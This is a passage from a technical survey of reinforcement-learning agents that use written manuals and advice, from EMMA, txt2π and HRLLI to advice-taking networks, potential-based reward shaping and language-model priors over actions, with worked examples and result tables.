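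An agent could still learn some meanings without playing, by counting which words tend to appear alongside which symbols. To prevent this, the researchers made some groups of objects always appear together in training. If a mage and a sword are never apart, the agent can't tell by counting which word belongs to which symbol, so it has to touch one of them and see what happens.

Their model, EMMA, matches each object to the manual through attention, a method that gives more weight to some inputs than to others. Each object e has a query vector q_e, and each sentence i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. EMMA represents the object as

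x_e = Σ g_i v_i, where g = softmax(q_e · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores for three sentences are 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, so the object's representation comes almost entirely from the first sentence.

EMMA puts this representation on the grid in place of the symbol. The rest of the network then only has to distinguish entities by the role their descriptions give them (enemy, message or goal), not by whether they are planes or mages.

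This made a large difference on test games, in which the objects that carry the message or serve as the goal never had that role in training. On the benchmark's second stage, txt2π won 94% of training games but only 0.3% of test games, below the 2.1% for an agent that acts at random. EMMA won 95% of training games and 85% of test games. Although txt2π had the manual throughout, it had apparently memorised which objects were safe, so it went wrong when the roles changed.

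Messenger has only 44 training games, while RTFM has millions of rule sets, so memorising was probably much easier in Messenger. A high win rate in training is therefore weak evidence that a system uses its text.

Hanjie and colleagues also altered the manuals at test time. EMMA won 78% of second-stage games when the manual included an extra sentence about an absent object, but only 33% when one of the useful sentences was missing. It won 75% when the manual used synonyms absent from its training. EMMA may not have learned to handle these synonyms from rewards alone, because its word vectors come from BERT, a pretrained language model that the researchers left unchanged.

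Negation caused more trouble. In a separate experiment, the training manuals sometimes contained sentences like "the mage is not the message", so the agent had to deduce the mage's role from the other two objects. EMMA's win rate on test games with such sentences averaged 59%, with a standard deviation of 33 points across three training runs.

The third stage adds objects that look the same but have different roles. A chasing mage may be an enemy while a fleeing mage is the goal, so the agent has to connect words about movement with its observations over several steps. EMMA won 10% of these test games, compared with 84% for expert human players. A version given the correct matches between sentences and objects won 80%, so the main difficulty was learning those matches.

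### Predicting what happens next

A win or loss at the end of a game gives a learner very little evidence about what dozens of words mean. The learner gets more evidence if it also tries to predict what will happen at every step. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (2023), which introduced a system called Dynalang, uses the example "I put the bowls away". The sentence helps an agent predict that it will see bowls when it opens the cabinet, so the agent can learn from the sentence even if bowls never earn a reward.

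In *Reader*, Dainese, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) built a system for RTFM that learns a world model, which predicts the next state of the grid and the reward for a move, given the manual and the goal. Before each real move, the system searches through possible futures in this model. The manual mainly helps the model predict who would win a given fight, and the search then finds a way to reach a fight the system would win.

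Dainese and colleagues tested Reader on eight variants of RTFM, with one or two monsters, simple or natural language, and fixed or shuffled sentences. When each system had a million frames of experience, Reader beat txt2π on all eight. When txt2π had 100 million frames, Reader still won on five and tied on three. However, they trained txt2π without the gradual curriculum it had depended on heavily.

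Searching before every move takes time. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) avoids this by training a policy inside a learned world model, so the finished agent can act without searching. Its model also matches sentences to objects through attention, much as EMMA does. It generalised better than earlier methods in several Messenger settings. A policy trained with Dynalang, which has no such matching step, failed on unseen games. Prediction gives a learner more evidence, but the learner still seems to need a structure that links each sentence to the right object.

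### One sentence every ten steps

The newest results on RTFM appear to be from June 2026. In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) returned to the idea of picking one sentence at a time. Their system, HRLLI, has a selector that chooses a sentence and an executor that acts on it for the next ten steps.

A small pretrained language model, MiniLM, turns each sentence into a vector. Another network turns the current situation, including the goal, into a vector of the same length. The selector scores how well each sentence fits the situation and converts the scores into probabilities. It samples a sentence from these probabilities in training and picks the highest-scoring one in testing. The executor's policy, π(a|s, z), depends on the situation s and the chosen sentence's vector z.

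RTFM gives no reward until a fight, so HRLLI also trains a model to predict rewards. The selector learns from the total predicted reward over its ten steps. It also gets a small bonus when the vectors of the situations that follow are similar to the sentence's vector. The executor learns from the real reward plus a fraction of the predicted reward.

The table gives average win rates. The planning oracle searches with the game's true simulator, so it can find out who would win a fight without reading anything.

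| RTFM variant | txt2π, 1 million steps | txt2π, 100 million steps | Reader | HRLLI, 1 million steps | Planning oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, simple language | 38% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One monster, simple, shuffled | 41% | 68% | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| One monster, natural language | 39% | 50% | 79% | 83% | 97% |
| One monster, natural, shuffled | 42% | 50% | 63% | 79% | 97% |
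| Two monsters, simple language | 9% | 24% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| Two monsters, simple, shuffled | 9% | 24% | 47% | 55% | 83% |
| Two monsters, natural language | 7% | 24% | 24% | 30% | 83% |
| Two monsters, natural, shuffled | 8% | 24% | 24% | 29% | 83% |

On every variant, HRLLI trained for a million steps matched or beat txt2π trained for 100 million. This is a large gain in sample efficiency, but HRLLI started with an advantage because its language model, MiniLM, had already learned a great deal about language from other text, whereas txt2π had to learn its vocabulary during the game.

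The two-monster results look weaker when compared with guessing. A competent player who ignored the manual, chose one of two items at random and attacked one of two monsters at random would win about 25% of games. By that standard, txt2π showed no sign of successful reading on any two-monster variant, even after 100 million steps, and neither did Reader on the two-monster variants with natural language. HRLLI's win rate was about 60% of the way from guessing to the oracle when the language was simple and the sentences were in a fixed order, but less than 10% of the way with natural language.

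HRLLI's 29% win rate is also lower than the 43% that the original txt2π reached under new rules, after training with a curriculum for about 250 million frames. Those txt2π games used a grid of the same size but larger teams. HRLLI learns from far less experience, but nobody has reported how well it would do with a similar curriculum or a longer run.

Its design may also limit its performance with two monsters. One sentence is enough when there is one monster, because the agent only needs to know what beats it. With two, the agent must first find out which monster belongs to the target team and then which item beats it, and those facts are in different sentences. The selector scores each sentence separately against the situation, so one sentence can't directly guide the choice of the next. A player who could use only one of the two facts would win about half the time, which is close to HRLLI's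 60% and 55% with simple language.

It is also unclear how much selecting sentences contributes to the results. Zhang and colleagues tested HRLLI with several parts removed or changed on the two-monster variants with natural language, where the full system won 30% and 29% of games. When the selector drew sentences at random according to their probabilities at test time, instead of taking the most probable one, the win rates were 29% and 28%. When they kept the selector's training from affecting the network that represents the situation, the win rates fell to 24% and 25%, the level of guessing. This suggests that learning to select sentences also helps the system represent the game. But each figure is an average of only three runs, and the full system was only five points above guessing.

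In a test with shuffled sentences, removing the reward model entirely greatly lowered the win rate. Replacing it with the game's own reward for the selector alone made little difference. The reward model therefore seems to matter mainly because it helps the executor learn to act, rather than because it helps the selector choose the right sentence.

The researchers also varied how long the executor keeps each sentence. Intervals of five to twenty steps worked about equally well, forty was slightly worse, and choosing a new sentence at every step was clearly worse. This supports keeping a sentence for a while, but it doesn't show how much selection itself helps, because every version selects a single sentence. Testing that would require giving the same executor a random sentence or the whole manual at once, and none of the reported comparisons does either.

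## How is written advice turned into rules or rewards?

Systems such as txt2π and EMMA had to learn the meaning of the words in their manuals through play, which took a great deal of experience. An older approach translates the text before it reaches the learner, so the learner works only with numbers. A sentence can become a rule that raises or lowers the value of an action, or a reward for making progress.

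A translator turns English advice into formal rules or rewards, and a learner uses them. The early projects tested these two parts only separately, so a good result for the learner is weak evidence of how the combined system would handle advice typed in English.

### Rules that become part of the network

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let a person watch an agent learn and give it advice at any time in a simple programming language. Their system inserted each piece of advice into the neural network that estimated the agent's action values, then continued training the network with Q-learning.

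The two researchers had published an earlier version in 1994. Nandivada (2000) explains it in more detail in the lecture slides *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*. The agent played a small video game with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. It could move or push in four directions, or do nothing. Its inputs measured how much of each surrounding sector each type of object filled. One piece of advice, in plain words, was "if an enemy is near in the west and an obstacle is near in the north, move east and then north".

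The system turned this advice into extra units in the network. One unit detected the condition. For example, its two inputs might each be 1 when true and 0 when false, with a weight of 4 each, and the unit might switch on when the weighted total exceeds 6. Two true inputs give 8, so the unit switches on, but one gives only 4. A strong link from this unit to "move east" raised the value of that action. The second move required memory, so another unit recorded that the agent had just carried out the first half of the plan and raised the value of "move north". Loops such as "keep pushing east until you are no longer surrounded" worked similarly.

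All of these links were ordinary weights, which later training could change. If moving east turned out worse than the network estimated, Q-learning would weaken the link, so poor advice would gradually lose its effect.

In the 1994 experiments, some agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one piece of advice, and then trained for 2,000 more. Other agents trained for 3,000 episodes without advice.

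| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminate enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Each piece of advice raised the total reward by between 30% and 52%. Advice about eliminating enemies had the largest effect on the number of enemies captured, and advice about being surrounded had the largest effect on survival. Adding units to a network can help by itself, as Branavan and colleagues' results with a scrambled manual suggested, but meaningless units probably wouldn't produce improvements that matched the subject of each rule.

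In Maclin and Shavlik's 1996 paper, agents ended up with about the same reward whether they received the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes. A second round of advice could bring further gains, and the paper's method outperformed a naive way of using the same advice.

The adviser had to write in the programming language instead of English, using terms such as "near" and "surrounded". A programmer had to define these terms for each game, in effect grounding them by hand.

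### English advice for simulated footballers

In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, including Shavlik, wanted to let people give such advice in ordinary English. They used a simulated football exercise in which three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two "takers" in a 20-metre square. The keepers earn a constant reward for each time step until they lose the ball, so an action value estimates how long they will keep it. The player with the ball can hold it or pass to either teammate.

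The formal language was CLang, which a robot-football competition used for instructions from automated coaches. A CLang rule consists of a condition and a directive. The translator built a rule by replacing one phrase at a time. For "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it went through four steps:

1. It replaced "player 2 has the ball" with a formal condition about who has the ball.
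2. It replaced "pass to player 10" with a formal action.
3. It combined "player 2 should" with that action to make a directive.
4. It combined the condition and the directive into a complete rule.

The program SILT learned these replacement patterns from examples. The researchers wrote English versions of 500 CLang statements, then repeatedly trained SILT on nine-tenths of them and tested it on the rest. It translated about a third of the new sentences completely correctly and most of the others "mostly correctly". But a mostly correct rule may still be useless, because an error in a single "not" can make it the opposite of what the adviser meant.

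The learner added the advice to its own estimates. The slides for Kuhlmann and colleagues' talk give the formula as

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + A(s, a)

The total value of action a in situation s is C + A, where C is the learned estimate and A is +2 if a rule recommends the action, −2 if a rule advises against it, and 0 if no rule applies. Suppose the learned values are 9 for holding the ball and 10 for passing. A rule in favour of holding raises its total to 11, so the player holds. If holding is really worth only 9, experience will lower C to 7, which makes the total correct. The learner can therefore cancel bad advice without changing the rule.

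The researchers tested four rules, which they described as first thoughts from watching the players' mistakes. For each rule they compared five training runs with five runs that had no advice:

- Holding the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres clearly helped.
- Passing to a teammate in a quarter of the field with no opponents also clearly helped.
- Passing when the lane to a teammate was open helped somewhat less.
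- Not passing along the edge of the field didn't help consistently, although one run seemed to benefit.

The two most useful rules improved the keepers' performance without making them learn faster, which surprised the researchers in the case of the rule about holding. This is odd because a learner that can cancel the advice should benefit from it mainly at the start. The rule about quarters of the field might have given the learner information it lacked, since the rules could use the full state of the game and the learned estimate had only 13 distances and angles. Missing information can't explain why the rule about holding helped, because the distance to the nearest opponent was already one of the 13 inputs.

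With two or more rules active at once, the players typically still did better than with no advice, but worse than with one of those rules alone. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggested that rules recommending different actions cancel each other out. If two rules each add 2 to the score of a different action, the preference between those actions doesn't change. A real manual contains hundreds of sentences, so this could be a serious limitation.

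The researchers tested the translator and the learner separately in these experiments. They tested SILT on sentences from the coaching competition and gave the learner four rules written in CLang. The talk listed translating English into CLang as future work. The football results are therefore about formal rules, although the paper's title refers to natural-language advice.

### A language for the whole decision problem

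A CLang rule recommends an action or advises against one, so it can't express a fact like "a key opens the door of its own colour". RLang, a small programming language from 2023, can express such facts. It is designed to cover every element of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task: the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards.

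The advice that a key opens doors of its own colour becomes a statement about how the state changes: if the agent toggles a locked door while holding a key of the same colour, the door will be open at the next step. "Touching lava ends the game with nothing" becomes a statement about states and rewards. "Fetch the key before you go to the door" becomes part of a policy. A parser turns these statements into a partial model of the world and a partial policy, and the learner fills in the rest from experience. The learner can also use the partial model to practise on simulated experience. For example, it can work out that a locked door is worth approaching once it has the key, even if it has never opened one.

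Benjamin Spiegel, one of RLang's designers, and colleagues later used a language model to translate English into RLang. The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies this kind of work as translating information about the environment. According to the survey, the translation is meant to keep the learner from having to handle the variety of natural language and to let it start with some knowledge.

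In RLang's style, the advice about the key could become this rule:

```
if carrying_key == 0.0 and door_open == 0.0:
    Execute go_to_key
```

A good translator has to supply conditions that the adviser took for granted. Here the rule must check that the door isn't open, which the English sentence doesn't mention. A MiniGrid agent can carry only one object, so it has to put the key down before it can pick up the box. Without the door condition, the agent would drop the key and then go back for it because it was no longer carrying one. Kadkol and Wong's language model included the condition when it wrote a policy for this task. Its rule for finding the key applies only if the agent has no key, the door isn't open and the key isn't directly ahead. If the key is directly ahead, the agent picks it up under another rule.

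A translator also has to link each term to the environment. Kadkol and Wong's language model wrote short functions to do this for rules that use the agent's own view. One checks whether the square in front of the agent contains the code for "key", and another searches the whole view for that code. Grounding the word "key" this way takes a few lines of code and no trials, because MiniGrid labels every square with the type of object on it. Messenger's symbols are arbitrary, so a translator would have nothing to link the word to.

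Translations can also go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Kadkol and Wong published a condensed version of the policy that the language model wrote for the easier task of just unlocking the door. A comment beside the rule for walking to the door notes that the agent already has the key. But the rule itself checks only that the door is in view. An earlier rule sends the agent to the key whenever it can see one, so the policy treats "no key in view" as if it meant "key in hand". An agent that saw the door first would walk up to it without the key and keep trying to open it. The comments describe the right plan and the code carries out a slightly different one. (What such flaws do to a learner is a separate matter.)

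### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

One practical advantage of turning advice into a reward rather than a rule is that any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use it without modification. However, the learner may pursue the extra reward at the expense of the real one. Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, combined rewards from the environment with feedback from an adviser, both to speed up learning and to tune policies to preferences that the environment's own reward didn't express. If the aim is only to speed up learning, the extra rewards shouldn't change which policy is best.

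Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to guarantee this in 1999. First, give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Then, whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

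The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) and −γΦ(s₁), and cancels. The potential of s₂ cancels in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In an episode of any length, every potential cancels except the first and the last. If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, the total is −Φ(s₀).

This total depends only on the agent's starting state, so it changes every policy's expected return from s₀ by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same.

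Suppose the potential is 0.5 when the agent is holding the key and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and dropping it gives 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If the agent drops the key one step after picking it up, the discounted value of the drop is −0.45, so the two rewards add up to zero. If the agent holds the key for longer, each extra step gives a reward of −0.05, and the discounted total after the drop is still zero.

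By contrast, a plain bonus of 0.5 every time the agent picks up the key lets it collect the bonus repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again for as long as the episode lasts. One bonus every two steps is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.6, whereas the box is worth less than 1, so the best policy is to stay beside the key and never open the door.

A smaller bonus may not solve the problem. Suppose the agent has just picked up the key and the box is ten steps away. With γ at 0.9, the box is worth about 0.39. Repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again is worth about 4.7 times the bonus, so any bonus above roughly 0.08 makes this a better choice than going to the box.

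Potential-based rewards are safe in this sense, but they don't necessarily help the agent learn. Under the potential above, the agent loses 0.5 when it puts down the key to pick up the box, even though it has to do this. The best policy still includes this step, but a learner that hasn't yet reached the box receives only the penalty. A better potential would be 0.5 when the agent is holding the key or the door is open. The agent would then lose only 0.05 for dropping the key in the second room, the same as for any other step. The guarantee holds for both potentials, so it can't be used to choose between them.

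Potential-based shaping is also closely related to a warm start. With the extra reward, the bracket in the Q-learning update becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If U(s, a) stands for Q(s, a) + Φ(s), the bracket simplifies to r + γ max U(s′, a′) − U(s, a), which is the ordinary Q-learning update for U. So a learner that stores its values in a table, starts from zero and receives the shaping rewards behaves exactly like one that starts with the value Φ(s) for every action in state s and receives no extra rewards. Eric Wiewiora published this equivalence in 2003. Kadkol and Wong's value warmstart, which gives every action in a state the same initial value, is therefore closely related to potential-based shaping, though the match isn't exact because they used a neural network and not a table.

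Because of this equivalence, a potential on states starts every action in a state with the same value, so it can't directly recommend holding the ball over passing it. A potential on each pair of state and action can distinguish between actions, but the extra reward can then penalise the agent for following advice. If the advised action has a potential of 1 and everything else has 0, an agent that follows the advice and then moves to a step with no advice receives an extra reward of 0 − 1 = −1. To avoid this, the learner has to add the potential to its action values when it chooses an action, which is essentially what Kuhlmann and colleagues' formula does.

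### Rewards from descriptions of play

This mathematics leaves the choice of potential open. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) calculated it from English in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Mooney had also worked on the football project, but they criticised its approach because someone has to engineer how each rule affects each action. For their system, LEARN, they instead trained a network to predict whether an agent's recent behaviour matched a sentence.

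The researchers used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of ladders, ropes, skulls and keys. Rewards are rare, which makes the game very difficult for unaided learners. The researchers cut 20 recordings of people playing into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to describe what the player should do in each one. They removed careless answers but left spelling mistakes in, which gave them 6,870 descriptions, such as "climbling down the ladder" and "go left jumping once".

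LEARN represents behaviour by how often the agent has used each of the game's 18 actions, expressed as fractions of the total. The network receives these fractions together with a sentence and estimates the probability that the two are related. Its training data included fractions paired with the correct description, fractions paired with a randomly chosen description, and descriptions paired with made-up fractions.

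During reinforcement learning, the potential is the probability that the agent's actions so far are related to the sentence, minus the probability that they are unrelated. It ranges from −1 to 1. If the agent moves left and the probability that its actions are related rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent receives an extra reward of 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2, or about 0.2.

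This potential depends on the agent's past actions as well as its present state, so the original theorem doesn't apply directly. Goyal and colleagues dealt with this by treating the action counts as part of the state. The counts have no effect on what happens in the game, so a policy that was best without them is still best in the enlarged problem. (As before, the potential has to count as zero when the episode ends.)

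LEARN was tested on 15 tasks. In each one, the agent had to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal, and the game's only reward was 1 for arriving. Three workers described a successful route for each task. The agent trained with PPO for 500,000 steps per run.

| | Without language | With language |
|---|---|---|
| Average successful episodes after 500,000 steps | 903 | 1,529 |
| Steps needed to reach 903 successes | 500,000 | 358,464 |

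Learning with the language rewards therefore took about 28% fewer steps. These figures give a 69% increase in successful episodes, although the paper reports 60%. Both averages probably reflect the easier tasks more than the harder ones, because learning speed differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, so the results for individual tasks are a better guide. Learning was significantly faster with language on 11 of the 15 tasks, significantly slower on one, and not significantly different on three.

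Goyal and colleagues then stopped training and let each policy play for another 10,000 steps. The policies trained with language were significantly better on 8 of the 15 tasks, with no significant difference on the other 7. On average they succeeded more than twice as often. Longer training might have closed some of the gap, because potential-based rewards can't raise the best performance that a task allows.

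The wording of the advice affected how fast the agent learned. In one task, the agent had to go left and then down. Two of the descriptions mentioned both directions, and both led to significantly faster learning. With the third, "move to the left and go under the skulls", LEARN's rewards discouraged moving down, and the agent learned no faster than it did without any text.

Language slowed learning on only one task, where two of the three descriptions included the word "jump". LEARN handled this word poorly, probably because people use it for jumping on the spot, jumping left and jumping right, which are separate actions in the game.

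LEARN ignores the order of actions and everything on the screen. "Go left, then down" and "go down, then left" call for the same fractions of left and down actions. "Fetch the key before you go to the door" would be nearly useless to it because that advice depends on the order of two objects. Goyal and colleagues think LEARN worked anyway because the player can interact with most objects in only one way, so "climb the ladder" amounts to pressing up.

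The 28% saving also leaves out the preparation. Besides the recordings and the 6,870 descriptions, the researchers needed a successful route for each task before anyone could describe it. They chose the language network and the strength of the extra reward for each task by training on the other 14. For a single new task, this preparation would take far more work than it saved.

### Rewards from Atari manuals

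Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, used the manuals that Atari's developers had published with the games, so they didn't need new descriptions. Their system, Read and Reward, works in two stages. A question-answering model first searches the manual for passages about the game and its objects, and summarises them. A second model then uses the summary to classify touching a particular object as good or bad for the player. When the system detects that contact during play, it gives the learner an extra positive or negative reward.

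The best-known result is for Skiing, in which the player must pass through gates marked by pairs of flags. The game penalises missed gates only at the end of the run, so a learner can't easily tell which of its many moves caused the penalty. A reward at the moment of contact makes this much easier. With Read and Reward, A2C, a standard learning algorithm, needed about a thousandth as many frames on this game as Agent57, the previous best system.

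That factor of a thousand does not measure the manual's value, because Agent57 differs from A2C in many other ways. Agent57 was a general system meant to do well on all 57 games in a standard collection. Wu and colleagues also reported that A2C itself improved on four games with rare rewards when it had the manual's help, which is better evidence of the manual's value, though less dramatic.

A reward for each contact isn't a difference between potentials, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover it. If the system wrongly labels an object as good to touch, the best policy under the combined reward may be to touch it repeatedly. Even a correct label could have this effect if the object stays on the screen and the bonus is large enough.

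### Language models as translators

By 2026, a general language model that writes code had largely replaced the separate components in these systems. LEARN trained its own network to connect sentences to actions, and Read and Reward used one model to extract passages from the manual and another to judge contacts. A current language model can read the advice, fill in what it leaves out and write an executable rule or reward function. Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2023, were early examples of this approach for rewards. Syed's 2026 experiments with key-and-door tasks build on the same idea, turning listed facts into rewards and blocked actions.

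Among systems that turn advice into rules, Kadkol and Wong's November 2026 system comes closest to completing what Kuhlmann and colleagues had planned. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the documentation for RLang, some example programs, and a description of the task, its goal and the available actions. They could also add a strategy in plain English. The model returned a complete policy, which the parser could run immediately. The system needed no training examples beyond those in the prompt, whereas the football project had needed 500 translated statements to get about a third of new sentences exactly right.

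The policy then supplied demonstrations for a warm start. For the version that imitates the advice, Kadkol and Wong kept only the successful episodes. They also added a second training target that looks ten steps ahead, so value spreads back from the goal faster.

They tested this on four MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each. The advised agents learned faster at first on all four, with the largest gains on the three tasks that involved keys and doors, where the unaided DQN stayed near zero for most of training. On the fourth task, which only required walking to a goal, the advised agent reached near-optimal performance much earlier, despite an initial drop when it began to learn from its own experience.

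This tests the whole route from English to a trained policy, which the earlier work on rules did not. It is less clear whether the agent's knowledge came from a person or from the language model. The plain-English strategy was optional, and the language model could draw on its prior knowledge of keys and doors. If it would have written the same policy from the task description alone, the person's advice added nothing. Separating the two sources would require running the system with and without the strategy, and Kadkol and Wong don't report that comparison.

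The translation also took more than a single request. The paper describes it as needing no interaction with the environment, but the researchers ran each policy, watched how it behaved and sent the model corrections in English when it failed, though the simplest task needed none. These corrections were also a form of advice, because someone had to recognise bad behaviour and explain it.

Engineers still supplied part of the vocabulary. When the language model had to write rules using only the agent's limited view, its policies sometimes walked in circles or alternated between the same actions. For another set of policies, Kadkol and Wong let the rules use the full state of the game and provided ready-made terms such as "at" a location and "go to" an object. With these, the model produced an optimal policy for the key-and-door task in eight rules. The full state probably accounts for some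 of the improvement, but "go to the key" is also a much easier rule to write when someone has already programmed "go to". Maclin and Shavlik's advisers also depended on a programmer's definitions of "near" and "surrounded".

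## What changes when a pretrained language model does the reading?

A system such as txt2π has to learn to read while it plays. A pretrained language model has mostly learned to read before the decision learner takes its first action. It has learned from a large amount of text that keys open doors and that "jet" and "airplane" mean much the same thing, so the decision learner doesn't have to learn this from reward.

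Pretraining leaves some grounding undone. The model links the word "key" to the concept of a key, not to a particular symbol or patch of pixels, so another program often has to describe the situation in words first.

The model also has knowledge of its own, which makes the effect of a document harder to measure. In *Mars* (2024), GPT-4 answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter, a small survival game used to test agents. If an agent built on GPT-4 plays Crafter well after reading about it, it may have had some of that skill before reading. A test of a manual should therefore compare the same language model with and without it, and a fuller test also changes the manual's contents.

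Researchers have used pretrained language models to suggest actions to an ordinary learner, to play directly from a document, and to write the whole policy as a program.

### A prior over actions

If we describe a situation to a language model many times and ask what to do next, the frequency of each answer gives a probability p(a) for each action. This is a prior over actions. A sensible learner would follow it at first and depart from it where experience shows that another action is better. One way to express this is to maximise expected return minus a penalty for leaving the prior:

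J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / p(a)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the prior. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy favours actions that are unlikely under the prior. λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ ln[π*(a) / p(a)] + λ ln Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

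J(π) = λ ln Z − λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π*(a)]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the best policy, and it is proportional to the prior multiplied by exp(Q/λ).

Suppose the language model strongly favours action A, but experience has shown that B is worth more.

| Action | Prior | Q | Prior × exp(Q) | Policy at λ = 1 | Policy at λ = 0.25 |
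|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Under the prior, A is 3.5 times as likely as B. B's extra value multiplies its odds by exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 55 when λ is 0.25. B becomes more likely than A under the policy when λ falls below about 0.8.

Before the agent has any experience, all the Q values are equal and the policy is the prior. If λ stays fixed, the prior's influence never disappears. In Thompson sampling, accumulating evidence eventually outweighs the prior, but here Q settles at its true value, so with λ at 1 the agent in the table would keep choosing the inferior action 55% of the time, however long it trained. Lowering λ during training avoids this, but an action with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent learns.

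### Learning to choose among a model's suggestions

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) derived this rule and built learners that approximate it. At each step, the learner gets five suggestions from a language model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). The researchers proved that this procedure approaches the rule as the number of suggestions grows.

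With only five suggestions, the match is rough. An action that the model gives a probability of 0.1 appears among them about 41% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.01 about 5% of the time. The learner also ignores unsuggested actions when it takes the maximum in the Q-learning update. This makes the problem much smaller, but it also means the learner rarely considers a good action that the model is unlikely to suggest.

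One of the tests was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores with up to 50 permitted actions at each step. On a task that involved picking up objects, the language model (Qwen-1.5, with 7 billion parameters) scored 0.19 when it acted alone. CQL, a version of Q-learning for recorded data, scored 0.03 when it chose among all permitted actions and 0.80 when it chose among only the model's five suggestions. On tasks absent from the training data, the combination scored 0.46 and the model alone scored 0.04.

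So a model that plays poorly can still be a useful adviser, as long as its suggestions usually include a good action. The value estimates also worked with suggestions from other models. LLaMA-3 scored 0.04 alone but 0.85 when it made the suggestions for a Q-network that Yan and colleagues had trained on Qwen's suggestions.

The clearest reduction in data came from a cooking game in which the agent has to deliver a salad. With 12,000 recorded steps, ordinary CQL scored 0.32, which means it had learned to chop the ingredients but not to deliver the dish. With 24,000 steps, it scored 1.33. When the language model's suggestions were added, it scored 1.01 with only about 1,000 steps. The paper reports a reduction of 90% or more, which is fair as a measure of how quickly the agent learns to deliver a salad at all. The paper has no results for the advised agent beyond 4,000 steps, where it scored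 1.19, so it is unclear whether the suggestions also affect final performance.

In these experiments, the prior came from what the model already knew about kitchens, not from a cookery manual, so the results measure the value of general knowledge rather than of a report. The same formula could be used with a document added to the prompt, which would condition the prior p(a) on that text.

### Starting a bandit from imagined people

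A language model can also supply imaginary experience. Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, did this for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some facts about each person before choosing what to offer. Their method has four steps:

1. It invents a large number of users, with details such as age, income and political views.
2. It asks a language model to answer as each user and say which of two options that user would prefer. It asks in both orders, because the order can affect the model's answer.
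3. It trains the bandit on these answers.
4. It continues training the bandit on real people's choices.

A test with real data used a survey in which 1,970 people had each chosen five times between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. Pretraining on a language model's answers for 10,000 imaginary people reduced regret over the first 1,000 real choices by 19% to 20%, with little difference among the four language models tried. With GPT-3.5, the reduction was 19% after 1,000 choices, 15% after 2,000 and 8% after all 9,855. These are percentages of the total regret so far, which keeps growing, so the decline doesn't mean that the learner lost its early gains.

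A second experiment, on emails asking for charity donations, found reductions of 14% to 17%. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4o played the donors. The experiment shows that one language model can predict another's preferences.

The method depends on the model's preferences resembling those of the people it imitates. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, tested it on surveys about vaccines, immigration and holiday travel. Where the model's preferences differed systematically from people's, the pretrained bandit could have more regret than one without pretraining.

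As in the salad example, the model used its own knowledge here. *LLM-Prior* (2025) is closer to using a report, because a person states a belief in words and the language model turns it into a Beta distribution. Given no information about a coin, the model produced Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability of heads as equally likely. For someone "quite confident" that the probability was about one half, it produced Beta(5, 5). For someone "very certain" that the coin usually landed heads, it produced Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9.

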